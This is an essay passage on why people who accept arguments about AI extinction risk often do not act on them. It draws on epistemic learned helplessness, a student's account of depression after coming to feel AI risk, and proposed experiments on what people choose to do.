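People may also have learned not to act on clever arguments. Alexander (2019), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends people who decline to believe an argument even when they can find nothing wrong with it. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastically different account of ancient history, and thought him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, as did the replies to them.

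Reading other cranks finally freed him. Each had apparently overwhelming evidence for a different origin of the Noah's Flood story, such as the fall of Atlantis or a change in the Earth's orbit, and they couldn't all be right. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and decided to believe archaeology professors. If someone now offers him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense but won't change his mind.

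He is following Bayes's rule for learning from evidence. Suppose he gives a strange theory a 5 percent chance of being true before he hears the case for it. If skilled advocates can make nine in ten true theories and nine in ten false ones sound convincing, a convincing case is no evidence for the theory, and he should stay at 5 percent. If they can do this for nine in ten true theories but only three in ten false ones, he should move to about 14 percent.

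Alexander thinks most people are right to refuse to be persuaded by arguments almost all of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. But he admits that only the people who never learn to refuse can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong, although they are also more likely to become terrorists or believe in homeopathy.

Someone with this habit could get full marks on the earlier sample test without changing their estimate. Unlike Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts the premises but won't draw the conclusion, they suspect that one of the premises is false and know they might not be able to find it. Some of Grace and Young's participants who didn't change their estimates may have reasoned this way. So may some of the people who told YouGov that extinction was likely, if they were nodding along as Alexander does. But the habit can't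 explain why people who have never heard the argument don't act.

It is harder to say whether this is prudent in the case of AI. Alexander resolved his difficulty by trusting the professors, but professors disagree about AI. He also praises doctors for ignoring new findings until many more studies have confirmed them. Waiting works if the patient survives it, but if the argument about AI is right, there may be no second chance. On the other hand, swindlers also claim urgency, so such a claim is no reason for people to be less skeptical.

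### Nothing useful to do

Carlsmith ends his essay with a scene from *Schindler's List* in which Oskar Schindler weeps because he could have sold his car and saved ten more people from the Nazis. One reader replied that Schindler could at least use money to save lives. Most people who worry about AI know of no such direct way to help, like the parliamentarian who feared going home aware of the danger with no idea what to do next.

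This may or may not be a failure at the third level of understanding. A person might have no idea what the argument would change if it were right, or might understand that it would require a treaty limiting what companies may build but know that she can't negotiate one herself. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking what governments should do and then, separately, what the respondent could do.

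The explanation is also easy to test. Researchers could recruit people who call extinction likely and give a random half of them a specific task, such as writing a short letter supporting the Sanders and Casar bill, along with an honest estimate of what letters achieve. If hardly anyone in either half had written a month later, the lack of an obvious act was probably not the main obstacle. ControlAI's briefings offer some support for the explanation, because many lawmakers signed once they had something to sign. But lawmakers have more influence than their constituents, and the briefings had no comparison group.

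### When the feeling arrives

*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a student's reply to Carlsmith's essay, describes one case in which coming to feel the danger of AI, as well as accept it, went badly. People who want the public to act on AI risk might hope for the same change in the public. About six months earlier, the student had begun to feel two things they had long accepted intellectually: that they would die some day, probably sooner than they would like, and that AI might soon transform the world and might destroy humanity.

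The student became depressed, lost much of their motivation to work, thought less clearly and put off their exams. They had been running their university's effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and felt they now ran it badly. They also cared less about helping others and more about preserving themselves. The student did examine their beliefs about AI much more closely and thought their opinions on AI safety had improved a little, but not enough to make up for the harm.

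The student warns against generalising from this. They had a history of obsessive rumination and other troubles at the time, and they had always been good at acting on beliefs they didn't feel, so they had little to gain from feeling this one. The two realisations also came together, and the fear of death alone might have caused most of the harm. Still, one person who replied knew of others whose mental health had suffered after they took pessimistic beliefs about AI to heart. Carlsmith replied that learning to live with such feelings is separate from working out whether they are accurate. The student suggested that some people who can act on a belief without feeling it should not try to feel it, but did not advise anyone to change their beliefs.

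This student did more about extinction while the belief in it was abstract and less once it was vivid. The usual inference, that someone who does little about extinction must not really believe in it, would have led an observer to conclude wrongly that the student's belief had weakened. Carlsmith, too, was working on AI risk during the years when he could not feel it.

### Choosing between acts

How much people do about AI depends on their hopes, their health, their free time and whom they care about, so doing nothing is poor evidence that they don't understand. An act that involves personal risk or sacrifice, like a lawmaker's signature, is better evidence of sincerity than of understanding.

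An observer can learn more from what people choose to do. According to SmarterArticles, Coxon told the BBC that some of his colleagues were making contingency plans and had looked at rural property. A remote farm could be useful in a pandemic or a breakdown of public order, both of which AI might help to cause, but it would offer little protection against a superintelligence that nobody could stop. These colleagues may have had the milder disasters in mind, or they may have wanted the comfort of doing something. Unless they copied their letters from a campaign's website, voters who write to their representatives about limits on AI training have a different danger in mind from those who write about age checks on chatbots.

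Researchers could use this by giving each participant $20 to divide among a group that wants laboratories to screen orders for genetic material, one that wants companies to test finished systems before sale, and one that wants limits on what companies may train. Participants would first divide the money as if the five-step argument were right and explain their choice, then spend a second $20 however they liked. If step four is right, nobody can count on stopping a superintelligence that already exists, so the security engineer would give the first $20 to the group that wants limits on training, though she might well give the second $20 to a food bank.
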